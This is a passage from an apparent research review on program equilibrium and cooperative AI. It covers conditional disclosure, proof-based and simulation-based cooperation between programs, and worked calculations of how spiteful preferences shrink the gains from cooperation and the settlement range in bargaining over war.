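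Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 submits a program that reveals everything, but only if country 1's program is bound to leave the weak point alone and offer country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1's expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.46.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games of this kind. Players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it would expect if the others punished it. The punishers share their private information with each other but not with the player who deviated.

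The authors expect AI systems to face the inspectors' problem too. A neural network may have no cleanly separate part that holds its intentions, so an AI system that shares its parameters to prove one fact about itself may also reveal others that an opponent can exploit. Conditional disclosure avoids this risk only if the agents can enforce the conditions. Clifton concludes that agents with both abilities always have an efficient equilibrium, and that only practical obstacles could stop them from disclosing.

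### Programs that need not match

Tennenholtz's copy-matching program is fragile, which is a serious limitation if different developers build the AI systems. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI, whose code would differ simply because the funds support different causes. Proof-based and simulation-based programs avoid this problem, but both have practical difficulties.

FairBot, the proof-based program of Barasz and colleagues, searches for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two programs that search only proofs of up to k characters still cooperate, provided k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this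 program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Their explanation of why two DUPOCs cooperate has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Standard methods in logic make such sentences possible.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so one can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together, these give a proof that both programs will cooperate.
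3. A DUPOC that finds a proof of cooperation cooperates. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly the content of Ψ, so Ψ is true.
4. The first three steps amount to a proof of Ψ. By step 2, there is then a proof that both programs will cooperate. Both find it and cooperate.

Each step adds some length to the proof, which is why k has to be large.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could safely have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but gets 5 by defecting against a program that always cooperates.

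Duclaux and colleagues have since verified cooperation proofs of this kind with Lean, a program that checks mathematics. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), how large k must be is still an open problem. The time needed to search through all possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, although Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try the known proof first. Cooper and colleagues raise the harder problem that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

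Simulation avoids that difficulty, because one can run a program without understanding it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduced a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. Suppose Row and Column both submit this program and the probability is 1%. Row's program has a 99% chance of simulating Column's, which makes its own random draw and has a 99% chance of simulating Row's, and so on. The chain ends, after 100 runs on average, when a program draws the 1% and cooperates. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, including the one actually playing, so both players cooperate every time. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 in an average of one game in 100 and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04, while a program that cooperates gets 3.

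Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with levels of simulation in place of rounds. A cheating program could win by cooperating in simulations and defecting in the real game, but only if it received different inputs in the two cases.

The program fails with three players because each copy would have to simulate two others, and each of those two more, so new simulations would start faster than old ones finished. Cooper and colleagues fix this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs halt with probability 1. But Cooper and colleagues find that the expected running time is infinite when the probability of acting without simulating is small, because the number of simulations grows exponentially with depth. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every payoff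 in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

### Spite matters before opposition is complete

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition is broader than a fixed spite weight λ. It also covers a vengeful agent that is indifferent to others until it believes one has wronged it, and an agent that directs its spite at a particular group.

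They argue that spite encourages conflict in two ways. It makes the losses from fighting feel smaller, because the spiteful side counts the other's losses as a gain. If each side loses 0.1 in a war, a side with λ = ½ feels a net loss of 0.05. Spite also makes winning more attractive, because the loser ends up with less. Neither effect requires the agents' interests to be completely opposed. Clifton therefore treats pure spite and unforgivingness as the extremes of a spectrum of "conflict-prone preferences", and argues that milder versions worsen all the ordinary causes of damaging conflict.

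The territorial dispute shows how this works for private information. Suppose country 1 now thinks country 2 is strong with probability 0.7, and there is no conditional disclosure. If country 1 cares only about its own share, the low offer is worth 0.38 and the safe offer 0.4, so it makes the safe offer and avoids war. If country 1 instead has a spite weight of ½, the safe offer is worth 0.4 − ½ × 0.6 = 0.1. The low offer is worth 0.7 if country 2 is weak and −0.1 if it is strong, an average of 0.14. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and the probability of war rises from 0 to 0.7. Yet if country 1 knew that country 2 was strong, it would still prefer the settlement, worth 0.1, to war, worth −0.1.

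Even a smaller amount of spite affects coordination. Suppose assistant 1 is unsure whether assistant 2 will choose slot 1 or slot 2. If assistant 1 has no spite, it should choose slot 1, its favourite, when it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that assistant 2 will do the same. With λ = 0.2, meeting in slot 1 is worth 2.8 to assistant 1 and meeting in slot 2 only 0.4, so the threshold falls to 12.5%. If both assistants reason like this, they will miss more meetings, although both still prefer any meeting to none.

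Spite also makes promises harder to trust. The loser of the lottery for the holy site already has a reason to fight on, and a spiteful loser has another, because fighting hurts the winner.

Those who expect transparency to bring peace have a good reply. If agents can disclose and commit as freely as the theorems assume, they can avoid the failures of information and commitment no matter how spiteful they are, as long as both prefer some settlement to fighting. In the territorial dispute, conditional disclosure would still allow such a settlement. The argument from spite is therefore strongest where disclosure and commitment are imperfect, or where the agents fail to coordinate.

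Macé and colleagues themselves raise another objection: making an AI system less spiteful could get it worse deals, because other agents may make better offers to an opponent they know is willing to fight. They expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may know little about the system's preferences. That reason seems less convincing when agents can read each other's programs, since reading them could reveal those preferences.

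They focus on spite mainly because an agent will generally try to preserve its own goals. A spiteful preference acquired early could therefore influence its behaviour indefinitely, whereas the agent can correct a poor bargaining tactic.

### A good equilibrium may never be reached

The folk theorem for program games describes the outcomes players can achieve, many of which are bad. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, remains a program equilibrium, no matter how much of each other's code the programs can read.

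Oesterheld, who designed some of the most robust cooperative programs, also takes this problem seriously. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms end up at mutual defection in program games as well as in repeated ones. They warn that each player may choose its strategy from an equilibrium that slightly favours it. If they choose from different equilibria, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor good for either player.

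Designers may not even be able to predict what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues study a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It seems more cooperative than DUPOC because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. But two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other. The four-step argument also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so each program finds a proof that the other will defect, and therefore defects.

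When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% wrongly expected the search for a proof to fail. Critch and colleagues argue that if designers can't foresee the result of a single game, it makes little sense to assume they have chosen programs in equilibrium with each other.

Duclaux and colleagues established that when the two programs meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which gives them 5 and 0 with the payoffs used earlier. Critch and colleagues warn, based on CUPOD's behaviour, that institutions cooperating only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection could start to defect once they become transparent.

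Incompatible commitments are a more basic obstacle, because programs can read each other only after the players have submitted them. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how this can go wrong in the scheduling game. Suppose each player expects the other to submit a program that holds out for its own player's favourite slot but gives way if it meets a program that never will. The best reply is a program that always chooses the player's own favourite slot. If both players reason like this, both submit such programs and both get 0, even though each program can read the other perfectly. Each player reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about what the other would submit, and by the time the programs could detect the mistake, neither could change its choice.

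Clifton accepts that better disclosure and stronger commitment do not solve this problem, since agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Partial improvements could also do harm. For example, if threats become more credible, agents may make them more often, and the losses from carrying them out may outweigh the gains.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a remedy: submitting a program that can renegotiate. The program works out what would happen if both programs followed their default instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they play the improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the scheduling game, the two immovable programs could serve as defaults, and renegotiation could move the players from no meeting to slot 3, where each gets 1.

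The players still have to agree on which improvement to accept, so part of the original bargaining problem returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. They prove that players then have no reason to refuse an arrangement that guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome.

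In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player. The paper shows that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general, so the players may still miss the meetings that pay them 4 in total. The proof also assumes that players are sure others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they choose to renegotiate when they have nothing to lose. These are fairly mild conditions for self-interested players. A spiteful player might not meet the second, since an improvement that leaves its own material payoff unchanged can still help its opponent.

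### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much spite it takes to cause conflict. Clifton's judgment that costless conflict is unlikely concerns only the most spiteful agents. It is not very reassuring if moderate spite is enough to start wars that both sides would have given something up to avoid, as it was in the territorial dispute at λ = ½. Whether AI systems would fight such wars depends on how many of the ordinary causes of conflict remain once the systems can read each other's source code.

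The outcome also depends on what the agents can concede. They can divide a territory, but a dispute over a holy site requires a lottery that both will honour. An unforgiving agent accepts neither a division nor a lottery. If both assistants in the scheduling game have a spite weight of ½, each would rather miss the meeting than attend in the other's favourite slot. They can still agree on slot 3, or on a binding lottery between the other two. Without either option, they have nothing to agree on, however well they understand each other's source code.

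The theorems assume that programs read each other completely and correctly, and Clifton gives several reasons why this might not hold for early AGIs. They may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or design a more transparent successor. Building such a successor could take time that a rival would use to get ahead. And some agents' willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that an opponent could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

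Finally, nobody knows whether AI systems would be spiteful. Macé and colleagues think that some training could favour spite, such as training that rewards agents for outperforming each other, and they are not confident that developers could prevent it in a system whose goals had already gone wrong. Their review of human behaviour offers mixed evidence, since a general wish to seriously harm others is rare but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous.

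## How much spite removes the gains from cooperation

Two players who want each other to do badly can still gain from reading each other's programs, unless they are very spiteful. If they are equally spiteful, the gains disappear only when each cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain. If one is more spiteful, the product of their spite weights determines whether any agreement could suit both.

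### A payoff matrix for spiteful players

Biologists call an animal spiteful if it harms itself in order to harm another more. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, asked how such behaviour could spread through a population. Write G for the matrix of one player's material payoffs in a symmetric game, with the player's own actions as rows and the opponent's as columns. The opponent's payoffs are then Gᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. When animals compete partly one-on-one, so that doing better than a particular rival matters, selection acts as if the payoffs were

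$$G - \lambda G^{T}.$$

Each entry is the player's own material payoff minus λ times the opponent's, which is the spiteful utility defined earlier. Morgan and Steiglitz write the weight as α and let it run from 0 to 1. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, writes it as β and calls it the "degree of spite". The matrix comes from a model of selection, but it also describes players with spiteful preferences. The uncited calculations below follow directly from this matrix and the folk theorem for program games.

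Morgan and Steiglitz apply the matrix to the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight. If the resource is worth 0.4 and a fight does 0.6 of damage in total, two Doves get 0.2 each and two Hawks lose a net 0.1 each. Without spite, two thirds of the population are Hawks in equilibrium. The share rises to 81% at a spite weight of 0.1 and to 100% at 0.2 or more, so even a little spite can make everyone fight when players can't read each other's programs.

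### How spite changes the balance of interests

If both players have the same spite weight, adding and subtracting their utilities gives

$$U_1 + U_2 = (1-\lambda)(m_1 + m_2), \qquad U_1 - U_2 = (1+\lambda)(m_1 - m_2).$$

The players have a shared interest in the total of their payoffs and opposite interests in the difference. Spite makes each player put less weight on the total and more on the difference. At λ = ½, the difference carries three times as much weight relative to the total as it does without spite, and at λ = 0.9 it carries 19 times as much.

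Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, who also worked on the commitment devices described earlier, split games in the same way. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, divide a two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, the split is

$$(A, B) = \left(\tfrac{A+B}{2}, \tfrac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{A-B}{2}, \tfrac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

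In the common-interest part, both players get the average of their payoffs. The zero-sum part is the remainder, half the difference between those payoffs. The split relies on every square matrix being the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric one (*Decomposition of games*, 2019). Equal spite multiplies the common-interest part by 1 − λ and the zero-sum part by 1 + λ.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors. Each chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place.

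| | Vendor 2: airport | Vendor 2: beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1: airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1: beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and together earn $400. They could earn $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport. If they can sign binding agreements and pay each other, Kalai and Kalai's solution adds the best outcome of the game's common-interest part, $340 each, to the value of its zero-sum part, $100 for vendor 1 and −$100 for vendor 2. Vendor 1 ends up with $440 and vendor 2 with $240, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 to go to the airport.

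If the vendors are equally spiteful and λ is below 1, the recommended places and payment stay the same, because spite only rescales the two parts of the game. But spite makes the agreement worth less to each vendor. Each earns $140 more than if both were at the beach, and values that gain at 140(1 − λ), or 70 at λ = ½.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with spite

With equal spite weights, the utilities in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma are:

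| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3(1 − λ), 3(1 − λ) | −5λ, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −5λ | 1 − λ, 1 − λ |

Defecting is still the best reply to either action, however large λ is. The same is true in Karev's example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each player can guarantee itself 1 − λ by defecting, and the other can keep it from getting more by defecting too, so 1 − λ is the minimax payoff.

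Suppose both players submit the program that cooperates with its copy and defects otherwise. Each gets 3(1 − λ), and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1 − λ. Readable programs can therefore sustain mutual cooperation at every λ below 1, and each player gains 2(1 − λ) over mutual defection.

The scale of a utility is arbitrary, so a smaller gain means little until we compare it with something else at stake in the same game. One natural comparison is with the loss from cooperating with a defector. The last column below shows how high the risk of that loss can be before a player prefers mutual defection.

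| Spite weight λ | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection | Gain | Cooperating with a defector | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −3.75 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0% |

So a cooperative equilibrium exists at λ = 0.9, but the players need to be almost certain that it will work.

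At λ = 1 the game is zero-sum, and every program equilibrium gives both players a utility of 0. Mutual cooperation is still one of these equilibria, because a player who leaves it also gets 0. The players don't care whether they get 3 points each or 1 point each, although someone who depends on their material success might care a lot.

Spite makes cooperation harder to sustain when it depends on repeated play instead of readable programs. Suppose two players cooperate in every round until one defects, and then both defect forever. A player who defects gains 2 + 3λ once and loses 2(1 − λ) in each later round. Without spite, the threat of permanent defection deters this if the players expect at least one more round on average. At λ = ½ they must expect at least 3.5 more rounds, and at λ = 0.9 at least 23.5. Readable programs avoid this problem because a deviator never gets the initial gain.

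Readable programs also extend cooperation in the Hawk–Dove game. They let two players agree to play Dove at any λ below 1, whereas without them everyone plays Hawk once λ reaches 0.2. For λ between 0.2 and 1, each player can guarantee itself only the payoff from both playing Hawk, and both playing Dove gives each 0.3(1 − λ) more.

### Players with different spite weights

We have no reason to expect two players to be equally spiteful. Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine (2017), in *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games*, let each player put separate weights on its own payoff and on the payoffs of others. Dividing both weights by the weight on the player's own payoff gives the form used here. A purely spiteful player, who puts no weight on its own payoff, is the limit as the spite weight goes to infinity.

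Let player 1 have spite weight λ₁ and player 2 have λ₂. Suppose an agreement would raise their material payoffs by a and b. Player 1 wants the agreement if a is greater than λ₁b, and player 2 wants it if b is greater than λ₂a. If both material gains are positive, both players want it when

$$\lambda_1 < \frac{a}{b} < \frac{1}{\lambda_2}.$$

There is room between these limits only if λ₁λ₂ is less than 1. When the product is exactly 1,

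$$U_2 = m_2 - \lambda_2 m_1 = -\lambda_2\,(m_1 - \lambda_1 m_2) = -\lambda_2 U_1.$$

If one player's utility is a negative multiple of the other's, the game is strictly competitive and neither player gains anything by reading the opponent's program. When both players give spite the same weight λ, this happens at λ = 1.

Under this condition, increasing spite rules out the most unequal agreements first. If both players have the same spite weight λ, the player who gains less must gain more than λ times what the other gains. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, one program equilibrium gives Row a payoff of 13/3 and Column a payoff of 1, the same as Column gets from mutual defection. Column accepts this at λ = 0 because it loses nothing, but rejects it at any λ > 0.

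If one player is much more spiteful, however, an equal agreement may fail even if an unequal one could work. Suppose player 1 has a spite weight of 2 and player 2 has 0.25, so the product is 0.5. Player 1 values mutual defection at 1 − 2 = −1 and mutual cooperation at 3 − 6 = −3. It would rather both players got less, so it refuses to cooperate on equal terms.

Player 1 will agree only if it gains more than twice as much as player 2, and player 2 will agree only if player 1 gains less than four times as much as it does. Both conditions hold if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects a third of the time. Player 1 then expects 11/3, a gain of 8/3 over mutual defection, and player 2 expects 2, a gain of 1. Player 1's utility rises by 8/3 − 2 × 1, or about 0.67, and player 2's rises by 1 − 0.25 × 8/3, or about 0.33. Programs that recognise their copies can enforce these terms.

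To get player 1 to agree, player 2, who is less spiteful, gives up one of the 3 points it would get from equal cooperation. It has to give up more as player 1 becomes more spiteful. The next table keeps player 2's weight at 0.25 and shows the terms at which player 1 is just willing to agree.

| Player 1's spite weight | How often player 1 defects | Player 2's material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 |
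| 2 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.91 |
| 4 | 43% | 1.71 |

When player 1's spite weight is 4, the product of the two players' weights reaches 1. Player 2 would still get more than the 1 point it gets from mutual defection, but player 1 would gain four times as much, which is enough for player 2's mild spite to cancel the value of its own gain. If player 2 had no spite, it could always find acceptable terms in this game, as long as player 1 cares at all about its own payoff. But against a spite weight of 10, it could get at most 1.31 points.

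These terms could also reward players for pretending to be spiteful. A program equilibrium with payoffs of 11/3 and 2 exists for purely self-interested players too, so player 1 could demand those terms without any spite. Player 2 could read player 1's entire program and still not know whether player 1 was spiteful or just bargaining hard.

The threshold is the same if players care about each other's satisfaction instead of each other's material payoffs. This is closer to how Macé and colleagues define spite, as a wish to frustrate others' preferences. Suppose each player's utility V is its own material payoff minus its spite weight times the other's utility. Substituting one equation into the other gives

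$$V_1 = \frac{m_1 - \lambda_1 m_2}{1 - \lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

If the product is below 1, this is a rescaled version of U₁ and represents the same preferences. At a product of 1 the formula is undefined, and above 1 it reverses the player's preferences, so the two kinds of spite are no longer interchangeable.

### When there is no suitable compromise

A product below 1 means that some division of gains would suit both players, but a particular game may not offer such a division. Suppose player 1 can accept or refuse a project that gives it 1 point and player 2 four points. If both have a spite weight of ½, player 1 values the project at 1 − ½ × 4 = −1 and refuses. A lottery doesn't help, because every mixture of accepting and refusing gives player 2 four times as much as player 1. Readable programs can't help either, since they can only choose among the game's outcomes.

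A side payment of 1.5 points from player 2 to player 1 would solve the problem, because each would then gain 2.5 points, worth 1.25 after spite. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) gives a more extreme example, in which player 1 can give up $1 so that player 2 gets $101. Player 1 has no reason to do this even without spite. If player 2 pays player 1 $51 in return, both net $50, and two equally spiteful players would want this deal at any λ below 1.

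A game can be strictly competitive even when the product of the players' spite weights is below 1. Suppose the players always receive the same material payoff, so that their interests would coincide without spite. A player with a spite weight of 2 values an outcome that pays each player m at −m, while a player with a weight of 0.25 values it at 0.75m. The first player prefers a lower m and the second prefers a higher m, so the game is strictly competitive although the product of their weights is only 0.5.

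Games like this are exceptions because their material payoffs all lie on a single line when we plot one player's against the other's. By the theorem of Khan and colleagues, a game is strictly competitive only if the players' utilities are rescaled opposites. When the material payoffs don't lie on a single line, the utilities m₁ − λ₁m₂ and m₂ − λ₂m₁ can meet this condition only if λ₁λ₂ = 1.

Spite can also prevent an agreement that everyone prefers, because the players choose separately. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) studies a market in which two sellers and two buyers decide independently how much to offer, and the total offers set the price. Trade is possible in equilibrium if nobody is spiteful. In one example, the sellers put a weight of ½ on each buyer's loss and the buyers have no spite. The only equilibrium is then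 no trade, because offering more goods benefits the buyers, which the sellers dislike.

Yet all four would prefer some trade to none. If each seller gives up one unit of its good and each buyer pays 0.9 units of the other good, each seller's utility rises by about 0.13 even after subtracting for spite, and each buyer's rises by 0.1. Readable programs could sustain this trade. Each program would make its offer if the other three programs matched it, and otherwise offer nothing. A trader who submitted a different program would have no one to trade with.

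### Agreements to destroy

When the product of the spite weights is above 1, no agreement that raises both players' material payoffs can raise both their utilities. But both utilities can rise when both players lose materially. For example, if each player has λ = 1.5, an outcome that costs each of them 10 points gives each a utility of −10 + 1.5 × 10 = 5.

For example, suppose each player owns something worth 10 points to itself and can either keep it or burn it. At λ = 1.5, burning it costs the owner 10 and pleases the other player by 15. Their utilities, measured from the outcome in which both keep their property, are:

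| | Column burns | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row burns** | 5, 5 | −10, 15 |
| **Row keeps** | 15, −10 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means burning one's own property. Both players keep their property if they can't read each other's programs. If they can, each can submit a program that burns its owner's property when the other program is identical and keeps it otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so reading each other's code lets them coordinate on a loss of 20 points.

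The hot-dog vendors would also waste resources at this level of spite. Kalai and Kalai's solution, applied to their spiteful utilities, sends both vendors to the airport, leaves 200 customers at the beach without hot dogs, and has vendor 2 pay vendor 1 $60. Each vendor ends up $120 poorer than if both had gone to the beach, but counts the other's loss as a $180 gain and so considers itself $60 better off.

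Such agreements require an outcome that gives both players less than they would get without an agreement. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no outcome that gives both players less than mutual defection does, so two players with λ above 1 defect whether or not they can read each other's programs.

Equal weights above 1 are extreme, since a player with λ = 1.5 would give up 14 points to make the other lose 10. But the product of the weights can exceed 1 when only one player's weight does. With weights of 3 and 0.5, both players prefer an outcome where the more spiteful player loses 2.5 points and the other loses 1, because it raises their utilities by 0.5 and 0.25 respectively.

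### Punishing a spiteful player

Spite also affects the threats that hold agreements together. Suppose a punishment does harm h to its target and costs the punisher k. A target with spite weight λ takes some satisfaction in the punisher's cost, so the punishment feels like a loss of only

$$h - \lambda k.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing a deviator means replacing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which lowers each player's payoff by 2 points. With spite included, the deviator's loss is 2 − 2λ, the same as the gain from cooperation calculated above. At λ = 1 this loss is zero and the threat no longer deters, because the punisher loses as many points as the deviator.

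The punishment that does the most material harm may therefore not be the best deterrent. At λ = ½, a punishment that lowers the target's material payoff by 10 and the punisher's by 8 feels to the target like a loss of 6, while one that lowers the target's by 7 and leaves the punisher's unchanged feels like a loss of 7. A fine that the punisher keeps deters a spiteful player even more, because the target also resents the punisher's gain. With the same λ, a fine of 7 feels like a loss of 10.5.

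Povey's *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2010) describes the opposite effect in altruists. A fine hurts them less if the money goes to other people, because they value those people's welfare. Altruists are also less willing to punish. Povey quotes Bernheim and Stark's (1988) warning that others may see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore the altruist's threats.

Spite can support cooperation by making people more willing to punish. Bowles and Hwang discuss experiments in which people contribute to a common fund and can punish those who contribute little. If participants enjoy harming free riders out of spite, contributions can come close to the efficient level. Unconditional altruism towards the group weakens this motive to punish.

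Spite can make threats of punishment credible, but this benefit matters much less in program games. After the other player breaks an agreement, a self-interested player might hesitate to carry out a punishment that lowers their own payoff, but a submitted program carries it out anyway. The other player can read the program in advance, so the threat is credible even if the punisher is not spiteful. The threat is still less effective against a spiteful target.

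## How spite narrows the settlements both sides prefer to fighting

In a dispute over territory or money, the sides can usually divide the prize in many ways. Readable programs can help them only if both prefer at least one division to fighting. Spite reduces the number of such divisions. If both sides are spiteful enough, or if one is spiteful and the other has too little to hand over, none remain.

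### The settlement range without spite

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each person, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

In the general version, side A gets a share x of a prize of size 1, and side B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. A expects p − c_A from war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + c_B. The settlement range lies between these limits, and its width is c_A + c_B, the total that war would waste.

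Fearon assumes that neither side likes risk, that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they want, and that war is costly to both. He mentions one exception, states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good". In *A Preference for War*, Trager (2024) notes that most formal models of conflict make similar assumptions about what leaders want, although scholars have not shown that all leaders have such preferences. Spiteful leaders have different preferences because they value the damage that war does to the other side.

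### Adding spite to the model

Fearon's model has no spite weights. The formulas below add them, with λ_A for A and λ_B for B, and the uncited results in the rest of this section follow by algebra.

1. If A gets the share x in a settlement, its utility is x − λ_A(1 − x), which equals (1 + λ_A)x − λ_A.
2. If the sides fight, A's expected utility is p − c_A − λ_A(1 − p − c_B), which equals (1 + λ_A)p − λ_A − c_A + λ_A c_B.
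3. A prefers the settlement if the first amount is larger. Cancelling λ_A and dividing by 1 + λ_A gives

$$x \;>\; p - \frac{c_A - \lambda_A c_B}{1+\lambda_A}.$$

4. The same steps for B give

$$x \;<\; p + \frac{c_B - \lambda_B c_A}{1+\lambda_B}.$$

5. Subtracting A's limit from B's gives the width of the settlement range:

$$\frac{(c_A + c_B)(1-\lambda_A\lambda_B)}{(1+\lambda_A)(1+\lambda_B)}.$$

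The fraction in step 3 is A's effective cost of war, measured in shares of the prize. Spite lowers it by making A's losses feel smaller, which reduces the numerator, and by making the prize feel more valuable, which increases the denominator. If λ_A is greater than c_A/c_B, the effective cost is negative, and A demands more than it would win on average by fighting.

The next table shows the range when the sides are equally strong, equally spiteful and would each lose 0.1 in a war.

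| Spite weight of each side | A's smallest acceptable share | Largest share B will concede | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting shrinks fastest as spite first rises from zero. A spite weight of 0.1 on each side removes 18% of the range, and a weight of 0.5 removes two thirds.

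The range closes when the product of the two weights reaches 1, as in the matrix games above. If both weights are 1.5, A demands at least 0.52 and B concedes at most 0.48. Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, find the same threshold in a different notation. They weight a player's own payoff by 1 − h and the opponent's loss by h, and show that the game becomes zero-sum when the two players' h values sum to 1. The spite weight used here equals h/(1 − h), so the h values sum to 1 exactly when the product of the spite weights is 1.

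The range's width depends only on the total cost of war, but how the sides share that cost determines where the range lies. Suppose a war would cost A 0.02 and B 0.18. The total is still 0.2, but A now demands more than its average winnings from war once its spite weight exceeds only 1/9.

Fearon points out that if both sides dislike risk, they prefer some settlements to war even when war costs nothing. Likewise, two spiteful sides whose weights multiply to 1 still prefer some settlements to fighting if each dislikes gambling with its overall utility, spite included. A taste for risk has the opposite effect, and Clifton lists it with spite among the preferences that make conflict more likely.

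### Why the width matters

Readable programs that recognise copies of themselves can in principle enforce any division within the range that both sides prefer to fighting. Even a range of 0.011 is therefore enough, provided both sides know exactly where it is.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose each thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Without spite, A demands at least 0.45 and B concedes up to 0.55, so they can still settle. If both have a spite weight λ of 0.5, A demands at least 0.517 and B concedes at most 0.483, so they cannot. In general, the sides can settle only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1 plus the width of the range of settlements they would both accept if they agreed on the odds. Without spite they can disagree by up to 20 percentage points, but at λ = 0.5 by less than 7, and at λ =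 0.9 by about 1.

Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds, so rational disagreement must come from information that only one side has. Programs that disclose this information would remove this source of disagreement.

A narrow range can also fall between the available settlements. Suppose the sides can divide the prize only into tenths, and A would win a war with probability 0.55. Without spite, both sides would rather give A 0.5 or 0.6 of the prize than fight. With spite weights of 0.5, the range runs from 0.517 to 0.583 and contains neither settlement.

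So far the cost of war has been fixed, but spiteful sides also spend more on fighting. Klumpp and Mialon model a contest in which each side chooses how much to spend and wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. When the sides are equally strong and have the same spite weight λ, their formula implies that each spends (1 + λ)/4 of the prize's value. In *Spite in Litigation*, Mill and Stäbler (2023) get the same amount for two evenly matched litigants who each pay their own costs.

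If spite raises the costs of war, the sides gain more by avoiding it. With these costs, the width of the range is (1 − λ)/2, which falls from 0.5 without spite to 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and 0.05 at λ = 0.9. The range narrows more slowly than with fixed costs, but it still closes at λ = 1.

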